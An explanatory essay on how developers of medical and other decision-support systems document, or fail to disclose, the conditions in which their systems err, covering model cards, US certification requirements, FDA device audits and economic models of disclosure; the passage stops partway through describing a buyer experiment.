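# How developers of decision-support systems document where their systems fail

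## What is a failure context, and where is it written down?

A decision-support system is software that gives a prediction, an alert or a recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Hospitals use such systems to warn that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or to move an urgent scan to the top of a radiologist's list. Public agencies use them to score applications, and armed forces use them to rank possible threats. Older systems mostly apply fixed rules written by experts. Many newer ones use statistical models that derive relationships from past cases. ONC (2024), the US government office that certifies medical-record software, defines "predictive" decision support this way. The category ranges from simple risk scores for hospital readmission to large language models that draft clinical notes. People can check a written rule for gaps by reading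 it, but they usually discover the gaps in a learned relationship only when somebody tests the model or when it goes wrong in use.

The advice often comes from one part of a larger product. An electronic health record, for example, stores notes, sends prescriptions to the pharmacy and displays a risk score. The score is the record's advisory component, the part that gives advice but does not act. An error in the score does harm only by influencing a person's decision, so it matters what that person knows about such errors.

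The developer is the organisation that builds and supplies a system. The deployer, such as a hospital, buys or installs it and decides which staff use it, on which wards and for which patients. The user receives the system's advice and makes the decision. One organisation can be both developer and deployer. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes an in-house institute at Duke University that builds models and puts them to clinical use. When different organisations hold these roles, knowledge of errors tends to be split in the same way. The developer has the test results, the deployer knows what kinds of patients it treats, and only the user sees the case at hand.

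### Failure contexts and other kinds of warning

A failure context is a describable set of conditions in which a system is wrong much more often than usual. The conditions may concern the patients, the site, the inputs, the task or the time. "Describable" means that a user can recognise the conditions before anyone knows the outcome. For example, "scans from the older of the two machines" could be a failure context, but "difficult cases" could not, because a user has no way to tell from that description which cases it covers.

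An invented tool will help to separate failure contexts from other warnings. Nurses at the entrance of an emergency department use it to sort arriving patients. It takes in age, complaint and vital signs, and either raises an "urgent" flag or raises none. Its developer could write any of these sentences about it:

- Failure context: "In patients who take beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, the tool is wrong in nearly half of cases."
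- Failure mode: "The tool sometimes raises no flag for a patient who needs urgent care."
- General limitation: "Accuracy may vary with the patient population and the quality of the recorded vital signs."
- Blanket disclaimer: "The tool supports, and does not replace, the judgement of trained staff."

All four sentences could be true at once, but only the one about beta-blockers helps a nurse sort the next patient, because she can check the medication list before she decides. The failure mode describes the kind of mistake to expect, but not when to expect it. The general limitation applies to almost any model, so it doesn't help her identify the patients for whom the tool may fail. The disclaimer concerns who is responsible rather than how the tool performs, and a developer could print it unchanged on an excellent product or a useless one.

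Real sentences do not always fit one kind. For example, "Performance may be lower in elderly patients" names a group but gives no error rate, so the nurse cannot tell whether the drop is small or large.

### How a true average hides a failure context

Suppose the invented tool is used on 1,000 patients. Of these, 900 are common cases and 100 are uncommon ones who take beta-blockers. Because these drugs slow the pulse, the tool can flag a well patient, and it may miss a very sick patient whose pulse doesn't rise enough to trigger the flag.

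| | Cases | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 900 | 846 | 54 | 94% |
| Uncommon cases | 100 | 54 | 46 | 54% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The developer can correctly advertise an accuracy of 90%, but that figure slightly understates the tool's accuracy for the 900 patients and greatly overstates it for the other 100. The tool is right for 54 of those 100, and tossing a coin would be right for about 50. A reader who saw only the 90% figure would expect ten mistakes among these 100 patients, but there are 46, almost half of all the tool's errors.

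The 90% figure also depends on the mix of patients. In a hospital where 300 of every 1,000 arrivals take beta-blockers, the same tool would be right 82% of the time.

Developers of medical models commonly report the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC has the same problem as overall accuracy, because it is a single number for all patients. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) object in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* that a clinician who has just received an alert cannot act on this number.

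### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume all is well when there is none, without giving due weight to other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a nurse rushes a well patient into the resuscitation room because the system flagged the patient, despite everything she can see for herself. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when she sends a grey, sweating patient to the waiting room.

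A user who does not know the failure contexts may be more exposed to both errors. If the nurse has only the 90% figure, she will trust the tool equally for every patient. That level of trust is about right for the 900 and far too high for the 100, and the screen does not show which group a patient is in. She will learn the difference slowly from experience, because over 20 patients she can expect about one error among the 18 common cases and one among the two uncommon ones, which looks like evenly spread bad luck. She also cannot safely assume that the tool fails where she would struggle. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged", strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easier ones. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable model could be given an input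 unlike its training data and confidently predict a low risk of cancer, leaving a busy clinician with no reason to consider alternatives. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes a related problem, in which people lose track of what the automation is and is not handling. This reasoning concerns only exposure to error, and it leaves open whether a nurse who knew about the beta-blockers would behave differently.

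### The documents

A developer who knows of a failure context can record it in several places. The most traditional is the instructions for use, which the developer writes and supplies with the product for the deployer and its staff to read. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act will make these instructions compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. Recital 72, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the instructions should include the system's "limitations of performance" and the known and foreseeable circumstances of its use. A developer might cover the limitations with a general statement, but describing the circumstances comes much closer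 to recording a failure context.

Model cards come from machine-learning research. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers issue a record of one or two pages with every model they release, for readers ranging from software engineers and purchasing organisations to policymakers and the people whom the model affects. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than those affected people. Information about failure can go into several fields:

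- "Out-of-scope uses" is for warnings such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens".
- "Factors" covers the groups of people, the instruments and the environments across which performance may vary. If the developer knows that a factor is relevant and has not tested it, the card should explain why.
- "Quantitative analyses" contains the results, broken down by each factor and by combinations of factors.
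- "Caveats and recommendations" takes whatever remains, such as groups missing from the test data.

The quantitative analyses matter most here because they contain the error rates. Mitchell and colleagues filled in a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model judged that someone was smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. This result identifies both a failure context (older men) and a failure mode (detecting smiles that aren't there). Men as a whole stood out for the opposite mistake, smiles that the model missed, so a breakdown by gender alone would have drawn attention to a different problem. Mitchell and colleagues also ask for confidence intervals where possible. The interval would be wide for the invented triage tool, whose 54 right answers in 100 cases are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 64%.

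The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose working group included members from hospitals and software companies, adapted model cards to medicine. Its draft template (CHAI, 2024) is meant for a tool's developer, either a vendor or a health system, to fill in and for hospitals to consult when they buy and oversee the tool. The fields include "Cautioned out-of-scope settings and use cases", "Known risks and limitations" and "Known biases or ethical considerations".

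A completed sample card for an Aidoc product that flags suspected bleeding in the brain on head scans shows how little such fields can contain. CHAI published the card as an illustration still under review, not as a model answer. Under known risks, Aidoc writes only that clinicians must view the full images and that false, missed or unavailable flags may slow the radiologist down. Under known biases, it writes "None". Elsewhere on the card, Aidoc lists slice thickness, contrast phase and the completeness of the data among the things it monitors around the clock. Any of these could be a failure context, but the card gives no error rate for them. The validation study used 220 scans from five sites and found a sensitivity of 96.15% and a specificity of 94.83%, which works out to four missed bleeds and six false alarms. Aidoc found no statistically significant difference by age, gender or location,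 but ten errors are too few to reveal much beyond a very large difference.

The "Model Facts" label is for a narrower readership, the front-line clinicians who act on a model's output. A team of developers, clinicians and regulatory experts designed it to fit on one page. Sendak and colleagues trace it to a planning meeting, where someone asked whether a model that predicted death in hospital could also be used to decide who should go to intensive care. Their colleagues had built the model so that staff could talk early with the patients at highest risk about the goals of their care.

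The team recalled an earlier pneumonia model that had rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. The forecast was sound because hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, but it would have been dangerous to use it to decide who could do without intensive care. The failure context here was a task, since the model and the patients were the same in both uses. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, which reports tests of the mortality model, includes an early one-page fact sheet that expressly rules out using the model to prioritise patients for intensive care.

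Failures belong under "Uses and directions" and "Warnings" on the label. The published example, for a sepsis model, has warnings against using the model outside the settings in which the team evaluated it, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation, and against letting it assign treatment automatically. These warnings are specific enough for a clinician to act on, but the ones about settings reflect the limits of testing rather than measured errors, and the model might work well in intensive care. A hospital that adopts the model needs a new label with performance figures for its own patients, so in practice the deployer helps write the label.

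Source attributes are the information about a decision-support tool that US health-software certification has required since January 2025. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). A predictive tool has 31 source attributes. If a company supplies the tool as part of its certified record software, it fills them in. If the hospital built the tool or bought it from a third party, the record-software company only has to provide the fields for the hospital to complete. The hospital selects the "limited set of identified users" who can read them, and ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged doctors to ask their managers and suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

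The attribute that concerns failure is "Cautioned out-of-scope use". One entry covers the tasks, situations or populations in which users should be wary of applying the tool, and another covers known risks, unsuitable settings and limitations. Suppliers must complete this attribute, but they may mark the tool's results on outside data and on the hospital's own patients as unavailable. Those results are the most likely to reveal a failure context at a new site. ONC set no minimum standard for any of the descriptions, so a supplier could complete the caution field with only a general limitation.

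The fullest record of failures is probably one that outsiders never see, the developers' internal list of known errors. These lists are made up of bug reports, customer complaints and reviews of cases that the model got wrong. Engineers and safety staff write them for one another in whatever format suits the team, and no common template has a separate field for failure contexts. Mitchell and colleagues ask for a version number on every model card so that readers can match each bug to the right version, and they assume that developers know of such bugs.

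The closest public counterpart is the risk analysis that certification required alongside the source attributes. Suppliers had to examine each predictive tool for risks to eight qualities, including validity, robustness and safety. However, they had to publish only a summary of their practices, and ONC let them decide how detailed to make it. A hospital reading such a summary may learn that the supplier has a procedure for analysing robustness, but not which patients the tool gets wrong.

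## How much do developers disclose about where their systems fail?

Developers seem to publish very little about where their systems fail, judging by researchers' audits of their public documents. This evidence is mostly indirect, because most auditors checked for something broader, such as whether a document mentions any risk at all.

### Reports that certification required

*Electronic Health Record Developer Adherence to Federal AI Risk Transparency Requirements* examines the risk summaries that US certification required of 35 health-record developers. The summaries varied widely in structure and detail and were often incomplete, but all 35 developers were certified as meeting the requirements. These findings show how complete the summaries were, but not whether they named contexts where the systems fail, since a developer could cover every required topic without naming one.

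eClinicalWorks, a health record company, addresses all eight required qualities in its six-page *Summary of Intervention Risk Management Practices* (2024). Under reliability and robustness, the company says it pilots each predictive tool with selected healthcare providers before general release, and that these pilots reveal "edge cases" that its development data may lack. It doesn't list any of these edge cases, though a hospital would want to know them. It also doesn't name the individual tools, so a reader cannot connect any of the procedures to a particular score or alert.

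eClinicalWorks's fairness check could also miss a failure context. Where the company thinks the risk justifies it, staff test for "demographic parity", which means comparing a tool's outputs for one group with its outputs for the general population. A tool can pass this test and still make more errors for that group. Suppose 20 of every 100 emergency patients need urgent care, both overall and among patients over 80. A triage tool that flags 20 of every 100 patients overall and 20 of every 100 over 80 passes the test, even if none of the patients over 80 it flags needs urgent care. It would then miss all 20 who do, and be wrong about 40 of every 100 patients in that group.

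Other companies' public statements also focus on procedure. Oracle Health describes an internal process for reviewing all the AI in its healthcare products. EHRYourWay, a smaller health-records company, begins its *Intervention Risk Management Practices* with a short overview that emphasises clinician oversight, vendor accountability and secure integration.

Incomplete summaries could pass because certification involved little checking of content. Developers attested to a certification body that they met the decision-support rules, and ONC confirmed in its 2024 guide that no test procedure existed. The certification body had to review each summary before issuing a certificate, but it had no required level of detail to check against. The same programme had a similar problem with the results that large health record companies had to publish on how their products exchange patient data in real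 use. *Meaningfully meeting the interoperability mandate* found that the companies generally did not report these results meaningfully, and suggests that the certification bodies' reviews may be at fault if they check only for completeness, not quality.

### Summaries of cleared medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the evidence behind the medical devices it allows onto the market. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries for 691 AI devices cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. They found 42 devices (6.1%) whose summaries linked them to at least one error or harm. The summaries mentioned user errors for 30 devices, algorithm errors for 29 and physical harm for 17, with some devices in more than one group.

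The examples of algorithm errors include false positives, false negatives, delays and corrupted data, which are failure modes rather than failure contexts. The 6.1% therefore covers hazards of any kind, and the share of devices whose stated hazards include a failure context is probably smaller.

Lin and colleagues also counted "bias assessments", meaning performance figures reported separately for different groups of patients. Such a breakdown can expose a failure context, as it did for older men in the smile-detection model card. They found breakdowns for 60 devices (8.7%): 49 by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity, five by body mass index, and one each by diabetes and skin tone. They did not record whether the breakdowns revealed differences between groups. All the categories they list are patient characteristics, but a device may also fail because of the scanner or the image quality.

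Breakdowns by patient group appeared for 19.3% of the devices cleared from 2021 onwards, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones. Lin and colleagues found no difference between the two periods in how often the summaries mentioned risks to health. Developers seem to be publishing more comparisons between patient groups without publishing more warnings. At least one recall in the study was for "missing precautionary statements".

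Several of the study's other percentages are easy to misread:

- The abstract gives the six devices with randomised trials as 1.6%. That is their share of the 368 devices with a stated study design. Their share of all 691 is 0.9%.
- The abstract puts the number of devices without a stated sample size at 385, but the results section puts it at 368. Only 368 matches the accompanying figure of 53.3%.
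- The results give 72.8% for "reporting of safety assessments" among devices that came through the FDA's usual route, known as 510(k), in which a developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The underlying count is of devices that did *not* report an assessment. Only 182 of the 668 devices on that route, about 27%, reported one.

The figures for health risks and bias assessments do not have this problem, because both are shares of all 691 devices.

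*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found somewhat more reporting on patient subgroups than Lin and colleagues did. It examined 903 devices on the FDA's list by August 2024, many of which Lin and colleagues would also have seen. The public record included a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903. Of those 505, 145 had information on sex subgroups and 117 on age subgroups, or 16% and 13% of all 903 devices. The equivalent figures from Lin and colleagues are 7% and 5%.

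The newer devices in the larger sample may explain part of this gap. The definitions also differ. Lin and colleagues looked for separate performance figures, while Windecker and colleagues say they recorded whether demographic information was available for each subgroup. A summary that gave the number of women in a study but not the error rate for women could meet the second definition.

Even overall performance figures were often missing. Windecker and colleagues found sensitivity, the share of true cases that a device detects, reported for only 183 of the 505 devices with a clinical study. They also found that some devices had a high AUC but very low sensitivity or specificity, so a buyer who saw only the AUC would not know that the device missed many cases or raised many false alarms.

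*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and most recent count, but it covers clinical trials rather than statements of limitations. The study looked for registered trials linked to every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and found them for 34 devices, or 2.5%. Three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The study cannot show how many developers disclose where their systems fail, but it shows that trials, an important source of knowledge about failures, are rarely available to the public.

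Only nine of the 34 trials reported any subgroup analysis. Five analysed results by sex, four by age and three by race or ethnicity, but none by language. The registry entries also list which patients the investigators excluded. Pregnancy was a reason for exclusion in 42% of the cardiovascular trials, for example, and nearly all the trials excluded children. A doctor could act on these exclusions, but like the sepsis label's warnings about settings, they describe limits of the testing rather than measured errors.

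The count of 34 is probably somewhat low, because Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through registry links on the FDA's summary pages and would have missed any trial that no page linked to. A few missing trials would not change the overall conclusion.

### Imaging tools and generative tools

Veterinary AI can be sold in North America without federal approval, so it shows what developers publish when no regulator reviews their products first. In *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure*, Brundage (2026) searched for clinical products on that market in November 2025 and found 71. Nineteen were imaging tools, which analyse X-rays and other scans. Forty-seven were generative tools, including programs that write up consultations and chatbots that suggest diagnoses. The other five were specialised products in areas such as cancer treatment.

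Brundage saved a copy of each developer's website and scored it on 25 items. On average, developers disclosed 6.4% of what the audit looked for about each product, and for 45 of the 71 products they disclosed none of it.

One of the 25 items comes closer to a count of failure contexts than anything in the studies of human medicine. Brundage calls it "limitations/failure modes" but explains it in terms of clear "do not use" conditions. The examples are foals and bandaged legs, both of which a vet can see before running the software. One of the 66 imaging and generative products met this item.

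| Developer disclosed | Imaging (19 products) | Generative (47 products) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figures or peer-reviewed evidence | 7 | 1 |
| An independent test set | 5 | 1 |
| Confidence intervals | 3 | 0 |
| Known limitations or failure modes | 1 | 0 |
| An evaluation of bias | 1 | 0 |
| Species, breed, age and sex of the animals in the data | 0 | 1 |

The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages that Brundage reports. Developers of imaging tools clearly published more about accuracy and testing, but the audit isn't good evidence that they disclose more about failure. If only one of the 66 products discloses its limitations, it has a 29% chance of being an imaging product by luck alone. The only developer that described the animals in its data also gave performance by subgroup, and it sold a generative tool.

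The count of seven imaging products with accuracy evidence may also overstate how well the group is documented. Brundage found that imaging developers frequently cite a peer-reviewed study of one narrow task, such as detecting an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, while marketing a complete "AI Radiology" platform that they say can identify dozens of other conditions. Brundage does not say how many products this describes. The error rates for the other tasks are unpublished, so any of those tasks could be a failure context, yet an audit that gives credit for "peer-reviewed evidence" will still record the product as having some. A vet who reads that such a platform is accurate may reasonably assume that the accuracy figure covers fractures and tumours as well.

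Imaging also trails on some measures in human medicine. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for only three of 1,059 radiology devices, compared with 12 of 126 cardiovascular ones. Imaging leads mainly in published accuracy figures, which are easier to produce when a scan has a right answer. Brundage accepts that open-ended text is harder to evaluate, but points out that a developer needs no complex statistics to list the animals in its training data.

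People also take advice directly from general-purpose models, the large systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates the companies that build these models on how much they publish about them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Changes to the index may explain part of the fall. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added new indicators, tightened several existing ones and included companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, bringing the total to 13 companies.

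Companies' transparency scores vary widely. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which still treated the 2025 edition as current in October 2026, reports scores of 95 for IBM and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. These scores do not measure how many failure contexts a company discloses, because the 100 indicators range from training data and computing power to a model's effects after release. A company could raise its score by publishing how much computing power it used, without disclosing anything more about when its model gives bad advice.

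The evidence on limitations in particular is thinner. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that companies often explain how to access a model but less often disclose its limitations. The summary gives no rate, and although Liang and colleagues studied about 32,000 public model cards in 2024, their results predate the models people consult now. These sources suggest that disclosure is patchy for current general-purpose models, but they do not show what proportion of developers name the conditions in which their models are often wrong.

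### Missing statements and empty fields

A developer may document where its system fails without publishing that information. eClinicalWorks keeps a "hazard log" for each clinical tool, in which staff record the hazards, their causes, the controls and the remaining risk. The company also places source attributes inside its software, and when it cannot remove a risk by redesigning the product, it adds a notice for the user. A doctor using one of these tools may therefore see a precise warning on the screen that is absent from the public summary, or may see nothing useful, and an outsider cannot tell which.

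The same uncertainty affects the device studies. Lui and Wang (2026) point out in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* that what a manufacturer submits, what FDA staff evaluate and what the public can read all differ. Legal and confidentiality constraints keep part of a submission out of the public documents, so the absence of subgroup results from a summary does not mean that nobody examined them.

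A 510(k) summary typically describes the device, its testing and its equivalence to an older product, and a developer might reasonably put warnings for doctors in the instructions for use instead. The finding that 6.1% of devices had a stated health risk is therefore weaker evidence of how much developers disclose. Lin and colleagues counted even a bare mention of false positives, so strict scoring cannot explain the low figure, but the choice of document might.

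Windecker and colleagues resolve part of the uncertainty by counting devices reported to have had no clinical performance study separately from those with no information about one. For 218 devices (24%), the developer stated in the submission that it had conducted no such study. A confidential manual for one of these devices could not have contained error rates from a clinical performance study when the device was cleared, though it could have contained results from laboratory tests. For another 180 devices, the public record did not specify whether a study had taken place, so private results might exist.

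Brundage had no way to find private documents, and excluded anything a vet could get only by buying the product, booking a demonstration, signing a confidentiality agreement or asking the developer. Whatever was missing from the website counted as undisclosed. This is a sound way to measure what a clinic can learn while comparing products, but it cannot show what the developers know or what they tell customers after a sale.

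Counting can also overstate disclosure, because a developer can fill in a field without saying anything useful. An audit that checks only for blanks can therefore identify bad reports but not good ones. It would count Aidoc's sample model card as complete, even though the card lists "None" under known biases. It would do the same for a summary like eClinicalWorks's, which has an entry for every required quality but names no condition to watch for.

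Brundage's scoring was better suited to this problem. Brundage gave no credit for phrases such as "world-class accuracy", and gave credit for an accuracy figure only if the developer also provided a sample size, a confidence interval or a citation. The drawback is that a developer that published a correct figure without this context received the same zero as one that published no figure. Brundage also did the scoring alone. Rescoring 14 products a week later gave nearly identical results, so the scores were consistent, but a second person might not have agreed with them.

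An auditor looking for empty fields has to read the entries and ask whether a user could recognise the conditions they describe. To find unpublished warnings, the auditor needs the manual, on-screen notices and completed source attributes that a customer receives for the same product. A hospital that already owns the product could make both checks.

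## When does a seller gain by leaving failures out?

Economists have two well-known accounts of what happens when a seller knows more about a product than its buyers do. In one, hidden faults drive good products off the market. In the other, sellers reveal faults voluntarily because buyers assume the worst about anything left unsaid. Neither is about software, but the conditions under which each holds help explain why a developer might publish an accuracy figure without saying that the system is much less accurate for some patients.

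### Lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) takes used cars as its main example. A car's owner gradually learns whether it is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad car. Buyers cannot tell the difference, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is too low to tempt the owners of good cars to sell, so the cars left on sale are worse than average.

A numerical model in the paper shows that this can stop trade entirely. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so a sale at the right price would leave both better off. If the going price is 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to buyers, who therefore refuse to pay 1. The same happens at every other price, because the cars on offer are worth,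 on average, at most three-quarters of the price to buyers.

Developers of decision-support systems could face a milder version of this problem. If hospitals cannot tell a tool with few failure contexts from a tool with many, they will pay the same for both, and a developer that spent money removing failure contexts will struggle to earn it back.

### Unravelling

Akerlof's car owners cannot prove that a car is good. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked what sellers would do if they could prove quality. A seller might have a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples, and may keep quiet about the number but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should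 conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

Economists call this process unravelling. It works only if the seller knows the number of apples, the label costs nothing, and the buyer can count the apples afterwards. It doesn't depend on competition, since Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable, so he does best by telling them everything. This holds only if buyers can detect that he has withheld something or, in Milgrom's words, can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

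### Three triage tools

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a triage tool, and any tool it is offered is equally likely to be worth 90, 60 or 30 to it. The tools differ only in how many contexts they fail in. Each developer knows what its own tool is worth, and the hospital pays what it believes the tool is worth.

If all the developers stay silent, the hospital pays the average, 60. The developer of the tool worth 90 can get more by disclosing, so it does. The hospital now knows that a silent developer's tool is worth 60 or 30, and it offers 45. The developer of the tool worth 60 then has a reason to disclose too. Only the developer of the tool worth 30 stays silent, so the hospital can infer what that tool is worth.

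Now suppose disclosure costs 20. The developer of the tool worth 90 still discloses, because it keeps 70, more than the 60 it would get without disclosing. The hospital again offers 45 for a tool whose developer doesn't disclose. The developer of the tool worth 60 now accepts that offer, because it would keep only 40 after disclosing. The tool worth 30 also sells for 45, one and a half times what it is worth.

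This second outcome depends partly on what the hospital expects. If the hospital assumed that any tool worth 60 would come with a disclosure, it would offer only 30 for a tool without one. The developer of the 60 tool would then disclose, because it would keep 40 after the cost of disclosure rather than receive 30. That developer always discloses if the cost is below 15 and never does if it is above 30. Between 15 and 30, silence can persist because the hospital expects it.

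Finally, suppose disclosure is free again, but the hospital infers nothing from silence and pays the average of 60 for any tool whose developer discloses nothing. The developer of the tool worth 60 then gains nothing by disclosing, while the developer of the tool worth 30 gains 30 by staying silent.

| | Tool worth 90 | Tool worth 60 | Tool worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free | Discloses, keeps 90 | Discloses, keeps 60 | Gets 30 either way |
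| Disclosure costs 20 | Discloses, keeps 70 | Silent, gets 45 | Silent, gets 45 |
| Disclosure is free, but the buyer ignores silence | Discloses, keeps 90 | Gets 60 either way | Silent, gets 60 |

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research on many markets and concludes that unravelling often fails in practice. One explanation it discusses is that buyers are inattentive or naive, and there is laboratory evidence for this. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some participants had private information that they could reveal to others. They revealed favourable information and withheld the rest, and their beliefs about how the others would react were accurate on average. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

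### Applying the conditions to failure contexts

Writing a sentence about beta-blockers takes almost no effort, but checking whether it is true can take a great deal. In the example of the invented triage tool, one patient in ten takes these drugs, so a developer needs about 1,000 ordinary cases to see 100 patients who take them. For a group that makes up one patient in 100, the developer needs about 10,000 cases to see the same number.

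The developer also has to pay for a test before it knows the result. Suppose an untested tool sells for 60. A developer that tests its tool and publishes whatever it finds will get 90, 60 or 30 with equal chance. That averages 60, so it has paid for the test and gained nothing. If it can hide a bad result and sell the tool as untested, it gets 90, 60 or 60, an average of 70, so the test is worth up to 10 to it. A duty to publish every result removes that gain and therefore this reason to test. Dranove and Jin credit the general argument to Matthews and Postlewaite and to Shavell, and give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose what they found. The arithmetic leaves out the developer's chance to repair the faults it finds, which is an important benefit of testing.

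Another difficulty is that hospitals cannot easily check a developer's claim that its tool has no serious failure contexts beyond those on its list. A hospital would need error rates for every group of patients, every ward and every type of equipment that might matter. When Aidoc entered "None" under known biases on its sample model card, a reader could not tell from the entry how hard anyone had looked. Hospitals have little reason to doubt a developer that admits to a failure context, since few companies would invent a fault in their own product. But unravelling starts with the best seller, which has to prove that its tool has no other serious failure contexts. If the developer of the 90 tool cannot show that its tool is better than the 60 tool, unravelling never starts.

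When a quality is hard to describe or check, Grossman's remedy is for the seller to guarantee the outcome instead. A car maker cannot easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. This remedy suits advice poorly. Grossman's main proof assumes that only the product's quality determines how often the bad event happens, but a missed case of sepsis may also depend on how the hospital set up the tool and what the doctor did with the alert.

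A developer may also be silent because it has no information to report. Dye (1985), *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, is the classic source for a model in which company managers may lack the information that shareholders want. Shareholders then cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. The same reasoning raises the price of the tool worth 30. Suppose there is an even chance that a developer has never tested its tool, disclosure is free, and the hospital reasons perfectly. Silent developers now include some with untested tools, worth 60 on average, and some with tested tools worth 30. There are three untested tools for every tested one in this group, so the hospital offers 52.50. A developer that knows its tool is worth 30 collects an extra 22.50 by keeping quiet. Even if only one developer in ten has not tested its tool, the hospital offers a silent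 developer 37.50.

A seller can gain by leaving failures out when buyers can't tell whether it knows about them. This condition may fit decision support best, because developers of complex models often don't know where their models fail, which makes ignorance a believable excuse. The excuse would be weaker if buyers were better informed. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, shows that the more likely investors are to be informed, the worse the news has to be before a firm withholds it. By analogy, a developer selling to hospitals that test tools on their own patients would have less to gain from silence.

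Hospitals might also accidentally punish developers for being candid. Suppose one developer tests its tool on twelve groups of patients and reports four contexts in which it fails, while a rival tests on one group and reports none. A purchaser who compares the lengths of the two lists will prefer the rival's tool, even though the list of four is better evidence of careful testing. The first developer would therefore gain by reporting fewer failures.

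Buyers have limited attention, so they cannot easily solve the problem by reading everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a fixed number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable facts, up to that limit, and a rational buyer can infer only that the others are no better. A developer with room for five figures on a web page is in a similar position and would probably choose its five best. Grossman warns that sellers who fear lawsuits may instead disclose so much that buyers can no longer judge quality from it. Buyers also cannot assume that a complicated document conceals bad news, since *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, a paper on financial reporting, argues that markets may react better to complex releases than to simple ones.

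Counting entries is also a mistake because tools do not rank neatly from best to worst. A tool that fails for patients on beta-blockers might suit a children's hospital very well and a cardiac ward very badly. The basic unravelling argument assumes a single scale of quality and buyers who all want the same thing. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, drop both assumptions and find cases in which even a high-quality firm prefers not to disclose when disclosure is free. Dranove and Jin explain that better-informed customers can become more sensitive to price, which forces firms to compete harder on it.

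Unravelling also requires that whoever notices an omission can penalise the seller for it. In a hospital, the purchaser and the user are often different people. The nurse who will use the tool needs the warning about beta-blockers, but she makes no offer that the developer could lose. The purchasing committee may compare price, overall accuracy and compatibility with the record system. It rarely sees individual errors, so it gets little of the repeated feedback that might make it more suspicious when a developer doesn't mention failures.

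### An experiment with buyers

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose among AI systems when some are poor. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person made 30 decisions: ten on whether a photograph of skin showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence, for every right answer, and learned the result after each round.

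Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. (One sentence in the paper says the poor systems were *wrong* 15% of the time, but the payoffs only fit if they were right 15% of the time.) Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the condition. The researchers did not tell participants how many and replaced the ten systems after every round so that nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

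The conditions also differed in what participants could learn about each system:

- With no disclosure, they saw only its name.
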